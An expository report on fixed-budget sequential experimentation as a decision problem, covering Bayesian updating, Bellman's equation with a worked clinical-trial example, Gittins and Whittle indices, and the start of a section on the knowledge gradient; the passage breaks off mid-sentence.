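# Sequential experiments on a fixed budget as a decision problem

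## The parts of the problem: knowledge, policy, updating, utility and budget

Sequential experimentation on a fixed budget is the problem of choosing a limited number of experiments one at a time, using the results of earlier experiments to choose the next. It comes up in drug development, materials science, clinical trials and online advertising, and has been studied in statistics, operations research and computer science. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the first statement of a simple version to a 1933 paper by the Yale biostatistician Thompson, who argued that even meagre data should guide action while more is being collected. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, divides the problem into five parts: what the experimenter knows, a rule for picking the next experiment, a rule for learning from the result,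 a measure of success, and the budget.

An example from drug discovery shows why it is hard to choose which experiments to run. A chemist can attach any of a number of chemical fragments at each of several sites on a base molecule. Every combination is a candidate cancer drug, and a test shows how many cancer cells it kills. Reyes and Powell (2020), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, put the number of combinations at 100,000 or more and the budget at 40 or 50 tests. Fifty tests would cover at most one candidate in 2,000. The chemist also has to choose the first molecule from general knowledge of chemistry, before there are any test results.

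### The five elements

Reyes and Powell, who come from operations research, divide any such problem into five elements. Let $N$ be the budget and $n$ the number of experiments run so far. The superscripts below are counters, not powers.

- The state $S^n$ is everything the experimenter knows after $n$ experiments that bears on what happens next.
- The decision $x^n$ is the experiment the experimenter picks on the strength of $S^n$: here, which molecule to make and test.
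- The result $W^{n+1}$ is what that experiment shows. Its index is one higher because nobody knows it when making the decision $x^n$. At that moment it is still a random variable.
- The transition function $S^M$ turns the state, the decision and the result into the next state: $S^{n+1} = S^M(S^n, x^n, W^{n+1})$.
- The objective puts a number, the utility, on how well the campaign went.

A policy, written $X^\pi$, is a rule that gives a decision for every state, so that $x^n = X^\pi(S^n)$. A campaign is the chain $S^0, x^0, W^1, S^1, x^1, W^2, \ldots, S^N$, in which the policy is the only thing the experimenter can design. Jacko's table of terms lists "strategy" in economics, "design" in biostatistics and "scheduler" in computing as other names for a policy. The things to choose among are called arms, treatments, alternatives or jobs, and this report calls them all options.

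The state can include more than beliefs. Suppose a laboratory has set up its machine for a cobalt catalyst, but the most promising next test uses iron. Switching takes time and money, so two laboratories with identical beliefs about every catalyst could reasonably run different experiments because their machines are set up for different catalysts. Reyes and Powell therefore separate the physical state (how the equipment is set up) from the state of knowledge, and add a third category for conditions such as humidity that drift on their own. In *Optimal Learning*, a textbook draft, Powell and Ryzhov (2018) complain that people have equated "state" with "physical state" since the 1950s, and so don't know what to do when only beliefs change. Most of the theory deals with problems of that kind, and from here on "state" means the state of knowledge unless otherwise noted.

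The state must also include the number of experiments left. If every outcome counts, an uncertain option is more worth trying with thirty tests left than with one, because a discovery on the last test comes too late to use. If only the final choice counts, a larger remaining budget still helps, because it lets the experimenter pursue questions that no single test could settle. Jacko's state for a trial of two treatments consists of the successes and failures on each treatment and the number of patients still to come. These five numbers add up to the size of the trial, so any four of them fix the fifth. If the description of knowledge does not determine how many experiments have been run, the experimenter has to track the count separately.

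### Knowledge and how results change it

The state of knowledge is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. Experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty, and a single best guess doesn't record how much uncertainty there is. The standard terms are "prior" for the state of knowledge before a result and "posterior" for the state of knowledge after it (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024, *Optimal experimental design*). Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible value of the unknown by the probability of the observed result if that value were true, then rescaling so that everything sums to one. For some families of distributions, including the two that cover most of what follows, the posterior has the same form as the prior, and updating only requires changing two numbers.

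The normal model suits outcomes on a continuous scale, such as strength or conductivity. Each option $x$ has an unknown true mean $\mu_x$, and the experimenter's belief about it is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\theta_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. A test returns the true mean plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_W$. The formulas are simplest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance: $\beta_x = 1/\sigma_x^2$ for the belief and $\beta_W = 1/\sigma_W^2$ for the test. After a test of option $x$,

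$$\theta_x^{n+1} = \frac{\beta_x^n\,\theta_x^n + \beta_W\,W^{n+1}}{\beta_x^n + \beta_W}, \qquad \beta_x^{n+1} = \beta_x^n + \beta_W .$$

The new mean is the average of the old mean and the result, weighted by their precisions. For example, suppose the prior has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the noise has standard deviation 2, and the result is 14. Both precisions are 1/4, so the old mean and the result get equal weight and the new mean is 12. The new precision is 1/2, so the variance is 2 and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.41. A second result of 14 would move the mean less, to 12.67, because the belief now has twice the precision of a single result.

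A test raises the precision by the same amount whatever its result, so an experimenter can work out in advance how sure they will be afterwards, though not what the new mean will be. Powell and Ryzhov prove that the new mean, averaged over all possible results, equals the current one. In the example, the expected new mean is 10. If the experimenter could foresee a shift to 11, their estimate should already be 11. A test that could not move the mean would waste budget, but the experimenter can compute beforehand how far a test is likely to move it. Before the test, the variance of the new mean equals the drop in variance that the test will cause. Here that is 4 minus 2, so the new mean has a standard deviation of 1.41 around 10.

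These formulas change only the belief about the tested option, so they won't work for the chemist, because fifty tests would leave the estimates for at least 99,950 molecules at their prior values. Reyes and Powell say this simple version has not fitted any problem they have worked on. Real options resemble one another, and the remedy is to let beliefs about them be correlated. In one of their worked examples, three options have estimated means of 20, 16 and 22. A test of the third gives 19, which lowers its estimate to 20.125 and the estimates for the two untested options to 19.625 and 15.5. For the molecules, they also replace the 100,000 separate unknowns with a linear model that has a few dozen, one for the contribution of each fragment at each site. Each test then gives information about every molecule that shares a fragment with the tested one. The transition function becomes more complicated,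 but the other four elements stay the same.

When each outcome is either a success or a failure, the unknown is the probability of success, $p$, and the Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent what is known about it. Beta$(a,b)$ has a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. After a success, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $p$, which adds one to $a$. A failure adds one to $b$. The parameters are in effect counts of successes and failures, and Jacko interprets their starting values as pseudo-observations, which the experimenter treats as if they had already been seen. The conventional starting point, Beta(1,1), is flat, meaning that every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

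The size of the starting tally matters as much as its ratio, because new data moves the estimate less when the tally is larger. Powell and Ryzhov compare three priors that all put the chance of success at one half, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 0.1, to 1, or to 10. After a single success, the estimates are 0.92, 0.67 and 0.52.

### Why the posterior is enough

An experimenter who keeps only the posterior discards the order of the results and most other details of the history, which leaves far fewer possibilities to track. In an exercise by Powell and Ryzhov, a baseball manager sends one of three batters to the plate, sees a hit or a miss, and chooses again. Each turn can go six ways, so after ten turns there are about 60 million possible histories, but only 3,003 possible tallies of each batter's hits and misses.

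Reducing the history to a tally loses nothing the manager needs. To choose well, the manager needs the chance of each result from each possible next choice, the tally that would follow, and the value of stopping at that tally. All three can be worked out from the current tally alone. A batter with two hits and one miss has the same posterior whatever order they came in, because the probability of the sequence is $p^2(1-p)$ in any order. The manager's reason for picking that batter doesn't matter either. The choice was based on earlier results, which the tally already includes, so it gives no further evidence about anyone's ability.

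In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, Powell defines a state as the information from the history that is necessary and sufficient to compute rewards, constraints and the next state. He concludes that every properly modelled problem is Markovian, meaning that the past matters only through the present state. This is true by construction, so the modeller still has to work out what belongs in the state. For example, the standard models treat laboratory noise as independent between experiments, but Reyes and Powell observe that real experiments run in streaks, because of a batch of material or the setting of a nozzle. A posterior over the true means is then not enough, because the last few results also contain information about the current batch, which the state has to include.

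### Policies, and how to score them

The right second experiment usually depends on the first result, so the experimenter needs a policy that can respond to results rather than a fixed list of experiments. A fixed list is also a policy, but it makes the same choices whatever the results. With two options, three tests and yes/no outcomes, there are eight fixed lists. A policy that can respond to results has to specify one choice for the start, one for each of the two possible first results and one for each of the four possible pairs of results. That makes seven choices, and so 128 policies. The best of these does at least as well in expectation as the best fixed list, because the 128 policies include the eight fixed lists. The number of policies grows so quickly with the budget that nobody finds the best one by listing them all. The standard alternative is Bellman's equation, which works backwards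 from the last experiment.

"Best" needs a utility. Wang and Powell (2017), in *MOLTE*, a description of their software for testing policies against one another, set out the two usual ones side by side. Terminal utility counts only the quality of the option chosen when the budget has run out:

$$U_{\text{terminal}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{\hat{x}}\big], \qquad \hat{x} = \arg\max_x \theta_x^N .$$

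Here $\hat{x}$ is the option with the highest posterior mean after experiment $N$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything uncertain at the start. Cumulative utility adds up the outcomes of the experiments themselves:

$$U_{\text{cumulative}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} W^{n+1}\Big].$$

A chemist has a terminal utility if forty failed molecules don't matter to her as long as the forty-first works. A doctor who experiments on patients has something closer to a cumulative utility, although which of the two fits a given case is disputed. The final choice in the terminal formula is the alternative with the highest posterior mean, regardless of how uncertain each estimate is. Powell and Ryzhov show that no other rule for this choice has a higher expected value once there is nothing more to learn.

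Both formulas are averages, but a laboratory runs its campaign only once. Reyes and Powell suggest that many scientists care more about the probability of passing some threshold, such as making a material strong enough to use, and say that researchers in experimental design have largely ignored risk. The framework can represent this goal by setting the utility to one if the final design passes the threshold and zero if it does not. This can change which policy is best. On one of Wang and Powell's test problems, the policy with the best average was not the one most likely to end on the best option.

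For any of these utilities, the experimenter can score a policy by simulation. Each run starts with a set of true means drawn from the prior. The policy chooses an experiment, the simulation generates a noisy result from the true mean, and the experimenter updates the state, repeating these steps until the budget is gone. The score is the average utility over many runs, each with a new draw from the prior. Reyes and Powell ask the reader to picture a hundred laboratories that all follow one policy and, through luck alone, end up in a hundred different final states. Wang and Powell used a thousand runs and generated the results beforehand, so that they tested every policy on the same results. For small problems with yes/no results, Jacko prefers to compute the score exactly, by backward recursion through all the possible tallies. Both methods average over truths drawn from the prior, so the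 score can be no more trustworthy than the prior.

### A running example, and two policies that fail

A clinic will treat $N$ patients and sees whether each treatment works before the next patient arrives. Its established treatment is known to succeed with probability 0.55. It knows nothing about a new treatment, so it gives that treatment's success probability a Beta(1,1) prior. According to Jacko, Bellman studied a similar problem in 1956, with one known and one unknown success probability, but with infinitely many patients and with later successes counting for less than earlier ones.

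The state consists of three numbers: the new treatment's successes $s$, its failures $f$, and the number of patients left. The posterior for the new treatment's success rate is Beta$(1+s, 1+f)$, with mean $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. Results from the established treatment don't change this posterior, and its own success rate is already known. The clinic wants as many successes as possible among the $N$ patients under cumulative utility, whereas under terminal utility it wants to adopt the better treatment afterwards.

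At the start, the new treatment has an expected success rate of 0.50, below the established treatment's 0.55, and a 45 per cent chance of being the better of the two. Somebody who knew its true rate would use it only if it was better, and would average 0.651 successes per patient. Using the established treatment alone gives 0.55, so learning can add at most about 0.10 successes per patient.

Pure exploitation is the policy of always choosing the option with the highest current mean. The clinic that follows it gives its first patient the established treatment, because its mean is 0.55 and the alternative's is 0.50. It learns nothing from the result, so it makes the same choice for every later patient, however many there are. It never tests the alternative, which had nearly an even chance of being better. This failure is also common in less simple problems. When Wang and Powell ran the policy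 on a standard test function with 225 options and a budget of 100, it got stuck on an option that only looked good.

Pure exploration picks options at random, regardless of earlier results. Half of the clinic's patients get the new treatment even if it has just failed twenty times in a row. The expected success rate is 0.525 per patient, so the clinic would have done better on cumulative utility if it had never experimented. Wang and Powell compared seven policies under cumulative utility on seven yes/no problems with between 4 and 30 options. Random choice performed worst on all seven problems, with budgets of both ten and a hundred tests per option. At the larger budget, its average loss per test exceeded the benchmark policy's by between 21 and 62 per cent of the gap between the best option and the worst.

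Choosing experiments at random does better under terminal utility. A clinic that tosses a coin for enough patients will learn the new treatment's rate and choose correctly, though it will have given half of them a treatment it already understood. Powell and Ryzhov add that when a few parameters describe all the options, widely scattered tests can estimate the whole curve better than tests clustered around the suspected peak. Without such a model, the chemist who tests fifty random molecules out of 100,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the best one.

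A simple fix is to exploit most of the time and explore with some small probability. Powell and Ryzhov object that somebody has to tune that probability for each application, and that a campaign needs more exploration early on and more exploitation later. When the policy explores, it also chooses among all the options with equal probability, including those that earlier results have shown to be bad.

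## The case for computing the best policy exactly

The oldest view on how to choose a policy is that the experimenter should compute the best one exactly. A prior, a utility and a budget determine which policy has the highest expected utility, and the experimenter can find it by working backwards from the last experiment. That policy explores only when exploring raises expected utility, so nobody needs to tune a rate of exploration. The mathematician Bellman, the statisticians Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, and later the statistician Berry developed this view. Its main difficulty is computing time, which limits it to problems with few options.

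### From Thompson to the two papers of 1956

In 1933 Thompson proposed a sensible rule, without claiming that it was the best one. *Thompson, Ulam, or Gauss?* (2024) describes the rule as giving each patient a treatment at random, with probability equal to the current probability that it is the better of the two. The clinic in the running example would give its first patient the new treatment with probability 0.45. If that patient got it and recovered, the probability would rise to 0.70 for the next patient. If the treatment failed, it would drop to 0.20. These probabilities do not depend on how many patients are still to come.

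Mathematicians worked on the problem during the Second World War without solving it. Jacko quotes the statistician Whittle, who recalled that it used up so much of the Allied analysts' energy that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

Robbins restated the problem with two coins of unknown bias in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), apparently unaware of Thompson's work. A player has $n$ tosses, chooses a coin for each, and gets a dollar for every head. The utility is cumulative because only the total winnings count. Robbins analysed the simple rule of keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. In the long run, this rule earns at most 17.2 cents less per toss than always choosing the better coin, while choosing at random can earn 50 cents less. Robbins credited the statistician Wald with the outline of a general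 inductive solution, but wrote that the best solutions to problems like this one were not yet known.

Two 1956 papers, one by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin and the other by Bellman, supplied the method. Both studied the case in which one option's success rate is known, as in the clinic. According to Berry and Fristedt's *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (1979), the papers differ in how they weight successes. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin gave every success up to the $n$th experiment a weight of one and later successes a weight of zero, which is equivalent to a fixed budget of $n$ experiments. Bellman assumed that the experiments never end and multiplied the weight by a constant factor below one at each step. The term "two-armed bandit", after the slot machine, also comes from the paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin.

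### Bellman's equation on states of knowledge

Bellman had already explained the general idea in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, a lecture published in 1954. Listing every policy soon becomes hopeless. Three yes/no tests of two options allow 128 policies, but 20 tests allow $2^{1{,}048{,}575}$. Bellman attributed the difficulty to "a demand for too much information". An experimenter needs only the right decision for the present state, not the whole future sequence of decisions. The lecture's "principle of optimality" helps to find that decision. In the best policy, whatever the first decision was and whatever state it led to, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for that state. If they were not, the experimenter could replace them and do better.

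Let $V_m(S)$ be the expected number of successes still to come when the state of knowledge is $S$, $m$ experiments are left, and the experimenter makes the best possible choices from here on. For cumulative utility,

$$V_m(S) = \max_x \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,W + V_{m-1}(S')\;\big|\;S,x\,\big], \qquad V_0(S)=0 .$$

$W$ is the result of testing option $x$, with one for a success and zero for a failure. The transition function gives $S'$, the state after that result, and $V_{m-1}(S')$ is the value of the remaining experiments from that state. The expectation weights each possible result by its probability under the current posterior, because the true probabilities are unknown. The maximum is taken over the available options. The condition $V_0(S)=0$ means that nothing more can be gained once the budget is used up. For terminal utility, the experimenter drops $W$ and sets $V_0(S)$ to the highest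 posterior mean.

Bellman's equation contains no separate term for exploration. Berry (1976), in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, lists two aims that can conflict: to give each patient the treatment that looks better, and to give each patient the one the clinic will learn more from. In the equation, a treatment that looks better has a higher expected $W$, and a treatment the clinic learns more from has a higher expected $V_{m-1}(S')$, because the clinic can make better choices later. Both are numbers of successes, so they can be added.

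The calculation, called backward induction, starts with the last experiment. With one experiment left, the best choice in every state is the option with the highest mean, which gives $V_1$ for every state. From $V_1$, a program can compute $V_2$ for every state, then $V_3$, and so on back to the start. For two treatments of unknown quality and 20 patients, there are 8,855 tallies at which the clinic must choose a treatment, and the program visits each once.

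### The clinic's problem solved

Write $(a,b)$ for the two parameters of the new treatment's posterior, which start at $(1,1)$. With the established treatment's known rate of 0.55, Bellman's equation becomes

$$V_m(a,b)=\max\Big\{\,0.55+V_{m-1}(a,b),\;\; \tfrac{a}{a+b}\big[1+V_{m-1}(a{+}1,b)\big]+\tfrac{b}{a+b}\,V_{m-1}(a,b{+}1)\Big\}.$$

The expression before the comma is for the established treatment, which leaves the state unchanged. The expression after the comma is for the new treatment and has one branch for a success and one for a failure.

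With one patient, the established treatment gives 0.55 expected successes and the new one gives 0.50. No patients follow, so information has no value, and the clinic uses the established treatment.

**Two patients.** Suppose the first patient gets the new treatment. With probability 1/2 it works. The posterior is then Beta(2,1) with mean 0.667, and the second patient should get the new treatment too. With probability 1/2 it fails, the mean drops to 0.333, and the second patient should get the established treatment at 0.55. The total is

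$$0.5+\tfrac12(0.667)+\tfrac12(0.55)=1.108 .$$

If the first patient gets the established treatment, the clinic learns nothing and gives the second patient the same treatment, for an expected total of 1.100 successes. Trying the new treatment first lowers the first patient's chance of success by 0.05, but it raises the second patient's chance by 0.117 half of the time, or 0.058 on average.

**Three patients.** If the first patient gets the new treatment and it works, two patients remain and the posterior is Beta(2,1). The second patient should get the new treatment again. It works with probability 2/3, which raises the mean to 0.75, and the third patient gets it as well. If it fails, the mean is back at 0.50 and the third patient gets the established treatment. These two patients are worth $0.667+\tfrac23(0.75)+\tfrac13(0.55)=1.350$. If instead the new treatment fails on the first patient,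 a further try on the second would give 0.883 in total, against 1.100 for the established treatment on both. So the clinic switches, and the value of starting with the new treatment is

$$0.5+\tfrac12(1.350)+\tfrac12(1.100)=1.725 .$$

Starting with the established treatment gives 0.55 and then the two-patient problem, for a total of 1.658.

| Patients | New treatment first | Established treatment first | Established treatment only |
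|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 1.108 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 3 | 1.725 | 1.658 | 1.650 |
| 4 | 2.342 | 2.275 | 2.200 |

The figures in the two middle columns assume the best possible choices after the first patient. Starting with the new treatment, rather than never trying it, adds an average of 0.008 successes with two patients and 0.142 with four. With 20 patients, the best policy gives an average of 12.38 successes, compared with 11.00 for the established treatment alone. Knowing the new treatment's true rate from the start would raise the average to 13.03, so the best policy achieves about two thirds of the gain possible with perfect knowledge.

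With a larger budget, the best policy also keeps trying the new treatment after more failures, without anyone having to choose a rate of exploration. With 19 patients or fewer, if the new treatment fails on the first patient, the best policy gives everyone else the established one. With 20, it tries the new treatment again, although the estimated success rate is then only 0.333 and trying again gains only about 0.006 successes. Berry remarks that with a large enough budget the best policy can keep using the new treatment through an arbitrarily long run of failures, as long as the prior leaves some chance that it is the better one.

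### What the best policy looks like

The numbers depend on the prior, but researchers have proved some general facts about the best policy. When one option's success rate is known, a test of that option should always be followed by another test of it. Berry and Fristedt proved this for a broad class of weights on successes, which includes the fixed budget and Bellman's discounting. In a clinical trial, for example, giving a patient the established treatment, whose success rate is known, adds no knowledge and reduces the remaining budget by one. If experimenting wasn't worthwhile before, it is even less worthwhile now. The best policy therefore starts with a run of tests on the new treatment, which may be empty or last for the whole trial, and then switches to the established treatment for good.

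With two unknown options, the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times. Berry (1972), in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, proved a partial rule for this case, called "stay with a winner". If the prior treats the two success rates as independent, the best policy repeats its last choice whenever that choice succeeded. After a failure, it sometimes switches and sometimes stays, depending on the tallies and the budget. Robbins's coin rule is therefore correct to stay after heads, but it sometimes switches after tails when the best policy would stay.

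Stay-with-a-winner can fail when the success rates are linked. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin found a case in which the only optimal policy switches after a success and stays after a failure. For example, suppose two patients have the same disease, which is of a treatable type with probability 0.3. If it is treatable, treatment A works with probability 0.9 and treatment B always works. If it is not, A works with probability 0.1 and B never works. A is the better choice for the first patient, with a success probability of 0.34 against 0.30 for B. If A succeeds, the disease is probably treatable, so the second patient should get B. If A fails, the disease is probably not treatable, in which case only A can work, so the second patient should get A. This policy yields 0.70 expected successes, compared with 0.67 for the best policy that starts with B.

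The best policy is simple when the clinic knows that one treatment works with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, but not which is which. Feldman proved in 1962 that the clinic should then treat each patient as if that patient were the last. With even odds at the start, this means using the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures. Berry calculates that over 100 patients this gives an average success rate of 0.740, so the better treatment goes to 98 of them on average. Planning further ahead doesn't improve the results because both treatments are equally informative about which one is better. In *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, Kelley (1974) found the exact conditions under which planning one patient at a time is optimal for priors that allow only two possible pairs of success rates.

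Outside such cases the best policy is a long table with no short description. Berry, a leading developer of the exact approach, counted this against it, writing that an optimal procedure is hard to find and, once found, "difficult to describe and cumbersome to communicate". Berry's 1976 report therefore proposes replacing the prior with one that has only two possible pairs of rates, then using Feldman's rule, which a doctor could apply by hand. Measuring how much such shortcuts lose requires the exact answer.

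### How far the computation reaches

In 1964 Steck ran backward induction for two unknown treatments on a Univac 1105, a computer with 54 kilobytes of memory. The calculation discounted later successes and looked 25 patients ahead. Berry reached 100 patients in 1978. According to Jacko, published results then hardly advanced for forty years, even though computers improved enormously. Most papers stopped near 100 patients, and several gave about 200 as the practical limit. In 2017 Williamson, Jacko and two colleagues wrote that a trial of 3,500 patients would need the most powerful supercomputer in the world.

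Two years later Jacko went past that number on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. In *BinaryBandit*, a description of the software, Jacko (2019) explains that the gain came mostly from not storing unnecessary numbers. A naive program indexes its table by all five numbers that describe the trial, and for 999 patients the table takes 7.1 petabytes. One of the five is redundant, and dropping it reduces the table to 7.3 terabytes. Only about 4 per cent of the remaining entries are tallies that could occur in the trial, and storing just those takes 312 gigabytes. The values with $m$ patients left depend only on the values with $m-1$ left, so the program can overwrite old values as it goes, which reduces the memory needed to 1.2 gigabytes.

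With these savings, Jacko could store the best action for every tally in trials of up to 1,440 patients, or compute only the first action and the value of the whole trial for up to 4,440. The first action is enough to run a trial, because the clinic can repeat the calculation after each result with one patient fewer. The computation took a few minutes for around 1,000 patients, a few hours for 2,000 and a few days for 4,000. The first "myth" Jacko lists about the two-treatment problem is that the exact solution is intractable.

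Pilarski and colleagues continued this work in *Optimal Policy for Bernoulli Bandits* (2021). They describe another way of organising the memory, which let them compute best policies for large budgets and for more than two options. In *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, Sokolova (2026) applies backward induction to trials of two treatments that may stop early, with a cost for every further stage. The resulting designs need 14 to 26 patients per treatment on average, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but they are much less likely to detect a real difference between the treatments. Backward induction maximises the utility it is given, so a designer who wants a high chance of detection has to include that in the utility. Sokolova's modified version does so, and improves the chance of detection while keeping the savings in patients.

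### Why many options or continuous results defeat it

Each additional option adds two more numbers to the state, its successes and its failures. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give a formula for the number of values that backward induction has to compute with $K$ treatments, flat priors and a horizon of $T$ patients:

$$\frac{(T-1)!}{(2K)!\,(T-2K-1)!} .$$

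For 100 patients, this is 3.8 million values with two treatments, 1.1 billion with three and 171 billion with four. The number of values grows roughly as $T^{2K}$, a rate also given in Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so better hardware helps less and less as $K$ grows. With three treatments, ten times as many patients means about a million times as much work. Jacko's tricks greatly reduce the memory needed but can't change this growth rate.

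Continuous results cause a different problem. With yes/no results, the possible states are pairs of whole numbers, and a program can visit all of them. In the normal model, the posterior mean can be any number, so there is no finite list of states. The program has to use a grid of values and, at every grid point, average numerically over the results a test might give. This is manageable for one or two options, but not for the chemist's 100,000 molecules, even after the linear model has reduced them to a few dozen unknown contributions. With 30 contributions and a coarse grid of ten values for each, there are $10^{30}$ combinations of estimates, and the program must also keep track of how uncertain and how correlated the estimates are.

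Zhu, Izzo and Ying (2022), in *Continuous-in-time Limit for Bayesian Bandits*, developed a way to approximate the best policy when the budget is very large. Any single result then changes the state only slightly, and a suitably rescaled version of the problem approaches one in which knowledge changes continuously. Bellman's equation becomes a differential equation, which Zhu and colleagues solve explicitly for several common problems and numerically for others. The computation needed for their approximate policy does not grow with the budget. But the equation still has variables for every option, so solving it remains infeasible for the chemist's problem.

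Exact solutions also assume that each result arrives before the next decision, which Berry admits is seldom realistic in medicine. If results come late, the state has to include the patients who have been treated but whose outcomes are still unknown, and the table grows again. Delay also reduces what any policy can achieve. In Berry's example, a trial of 200 patients compares two treatments with success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, but the clinic does not know which is which. The best policy has an average success rate of 0.745 if every result arrives immediately, but only 0.620 if each result arrives after 100 more patients have started treatment.

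### Giving each option its own number

An index rule avoids the explosion by scoring each option separately, so ten options require ten small calculations instead of a single enormous one. An option's score, called its index, depends only on what the experimenter knows about that option and perhaps on the time left. The experimenter then tests the option with the highest index.

The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, comes from a comparison like the clinic's, between the uncertain option and an imaginary one whose success rate $\lambda$ is known. If $\lambda$ is high, the experimenter should use the known option throughout, and if it is low, the uncertain option is worth trying. The index is the value of $\lambda$ at which starting with either option is equally good.

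For an option with a Beta(1,1) prior and one experiment left, the index is simply the mean, 0.500. With two left, trying the uncertain option gives 0.5, then 0.667 after a success or $\lambda$ after a failure, while the known option gives $2\lambda$. Setting the two equal,

$$0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\lambda=2\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\tfrac59\approx0.556 .$$

With three left, the experimenter who tries the uncertain option goes back to the known one after the first failure, whenever it comes. The same comparison gives

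$$0.5+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac23+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13\lambda\big)+\tfrac12\cdot2\lambda=3\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\tfrac{13}{22}\approx0.591 .$$

The estimated success rate is 0.500 in all three cases. The chance to learn adds the difference between the index and this estimate, which rises from 0 to 0.056 to 0.091. The clinic's established treatment succeeds at a rate of 0.55, which is above the first index value, 0.500, but below the second, 0.556, so the new treatment becomes worth trying once the budget reaches two.

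Villar and colleagues define the same index by letting the experimenter test the option and stop at any point in response to the results. The index is the highest ratio of expected successes to expected tests that any stopping rule can reach. With three tests left and a rule of stopping at the first failure, the expected numbers are 1.083 successes and 1.833 tests, which again gives 0.591. If later successes are discounted, later tests are too.

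Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that always testing the option with the highest index is the best policy, however many options there are. This central result assumes that the experiments go on forever, that each success is worth a constant fraction $d<1$ of a success one step earlier, that the experimenter tests one option at a time, and that the options are independent and do not change while untested. It splits a problem that had been impractical to compute directly for more than about two options into separate problems with one option each. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, gives a general method and free software for computing these discounted indices for yes/no and normal results, although the computation has a reputation for being hard.

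### Why the theorem fails on a fixed budget

Discounting by a constant factor is equivalent to a constant chance that the experiments end after each test. The expected number of remaining tests therefore stays the same as long as the experiments continue, and waiting reduces an option's value only through the discount. On a fixed budget, however, each test of one option leaves one fewer test for the others.

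An index rule can lose reward even when nothing is uncertain. In this example, three tests are left. Option A yields 7 the first time and nothing afterwards. Option B yields nothing the first time and 10 each time after that. A's index is 7, and B's is 20/3, or about 6.7, its average over three uses. The index rule therefore uses A first and B for the remaining two tests, which yield 0 and 10, for a total of 17. Using B three times yields 20. B's index was correct for three tests, but using A first left only two.

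The index rule can fail in the same way when the options are uncertain. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives counterexamples for normally distributed results and notes that others had long been known for yes/no results. Lattimore also corrects an earlier paper that had claimed, without proof, that the rule was optimal on a fixed budget. In general, the rule is optimal only when future results are discounted by a constant factor. The exception on a fixed budget is the problem that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin solved, where only one option is uncertain and the other's index is its known success rate, which doesn't change as the budget runs down.

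In 1988 Whittle proposed an index for a wider class of problems, called restless, in which options may change even while nobody is testing them. A fixed-budget problem is restless if each option's state includes the number of tests left, because that number falls for every option at every step. For the clinic, Whittle's index is the indifference value computed above, which is 0.500, 0.556 or 0.591 depending on how many tests are left. A Gittins index computed with a discount does not depend on the number of tests left, and Jacko reports that a policy using it tends to explore less than the best policy does.

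Whittle claimed only that the index should come close to the best policy when there are many options and the experimenter can test a fixed proportion of them at once. Weber and Weiss proved this in 1990 under some technical conditions. Their result doesn't cover an experimenter who tests one option at a time, so the evidence for Whittle's index on a fixed budget comes mostly from comparisons with exact solutions. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016), Kaufmann compared the two for two unknown treatments and budgets of up to 70, and found that the index rule performed very close to the best possible. Pilarski and colleagues, with their larger tables, found that the index rule chose differently from the best policy in up to 10 per cent of cases and was still nearly optimal, evidently because most of the mistakes occur where the options are nearly tied.

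For normal results Lattimore also worked out what the fixed-budget index looks like. If the noise has variance one, and the option's posterior has mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the index with $m$ tests left is

$$\theta+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\beta},$$

where $\beta$ grows almost in proportion to $m$ when $m$ is large. So the index is the current estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is proportional to the standard deviation and grows very slowly with the remaining budget. Many later policies add a bonus of this kind by design, whereas here it follows from the indifference calculation.

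With only two treatments, an index rule has a limited advantage over the exact solution. Jacko notes that the index on a fixed budget depends on three numbers (successes, failures and tests left), while the exact solution depends on four. Each index also takes 64 bits to store, compared with two bits for an exact action. Jacko therefore prefers the exact solution for two treatments and budgets of up to about 1,000 tests. With ten treatments, the exact solution depends on twenty numbers, while the index still depends on three.

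## The case for valuing one experiment at a time

A chemist with 100,000 molecules and fifty tests cannot feasibly use backward induction, and an index that scores each molecule separately doesn't account for what the molecules have in common. Frazier, Powell and their co-authors in operations research propose planning only one step ahead. For each possible experiment, the experimenter calculates how much it would improve the final choice on average if no other experiment followed, then runs the experiment with the largest average improvement. They call this average improvement the knowledge gradient. A policy that chooses each experiment as if it were the last is called myopic.

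Looking one experiment ahead takes far less computation than planning several ahead. In an example from Reyes and Powell's tutorial, with 100 possible experiments and ten possible results for each, there are 1,000 paths to consider when looking one experiment ahead and $10^{15}$ when looking five ahead.

### What one experiment is worth

Under terminal utility, an experimenter who stops now takes the option with the highest posterior mean. An experimenter who runs one more test first takes the option with the highest mean after the result. The knowledge gradient of a test of option $x$ is the expected difference:

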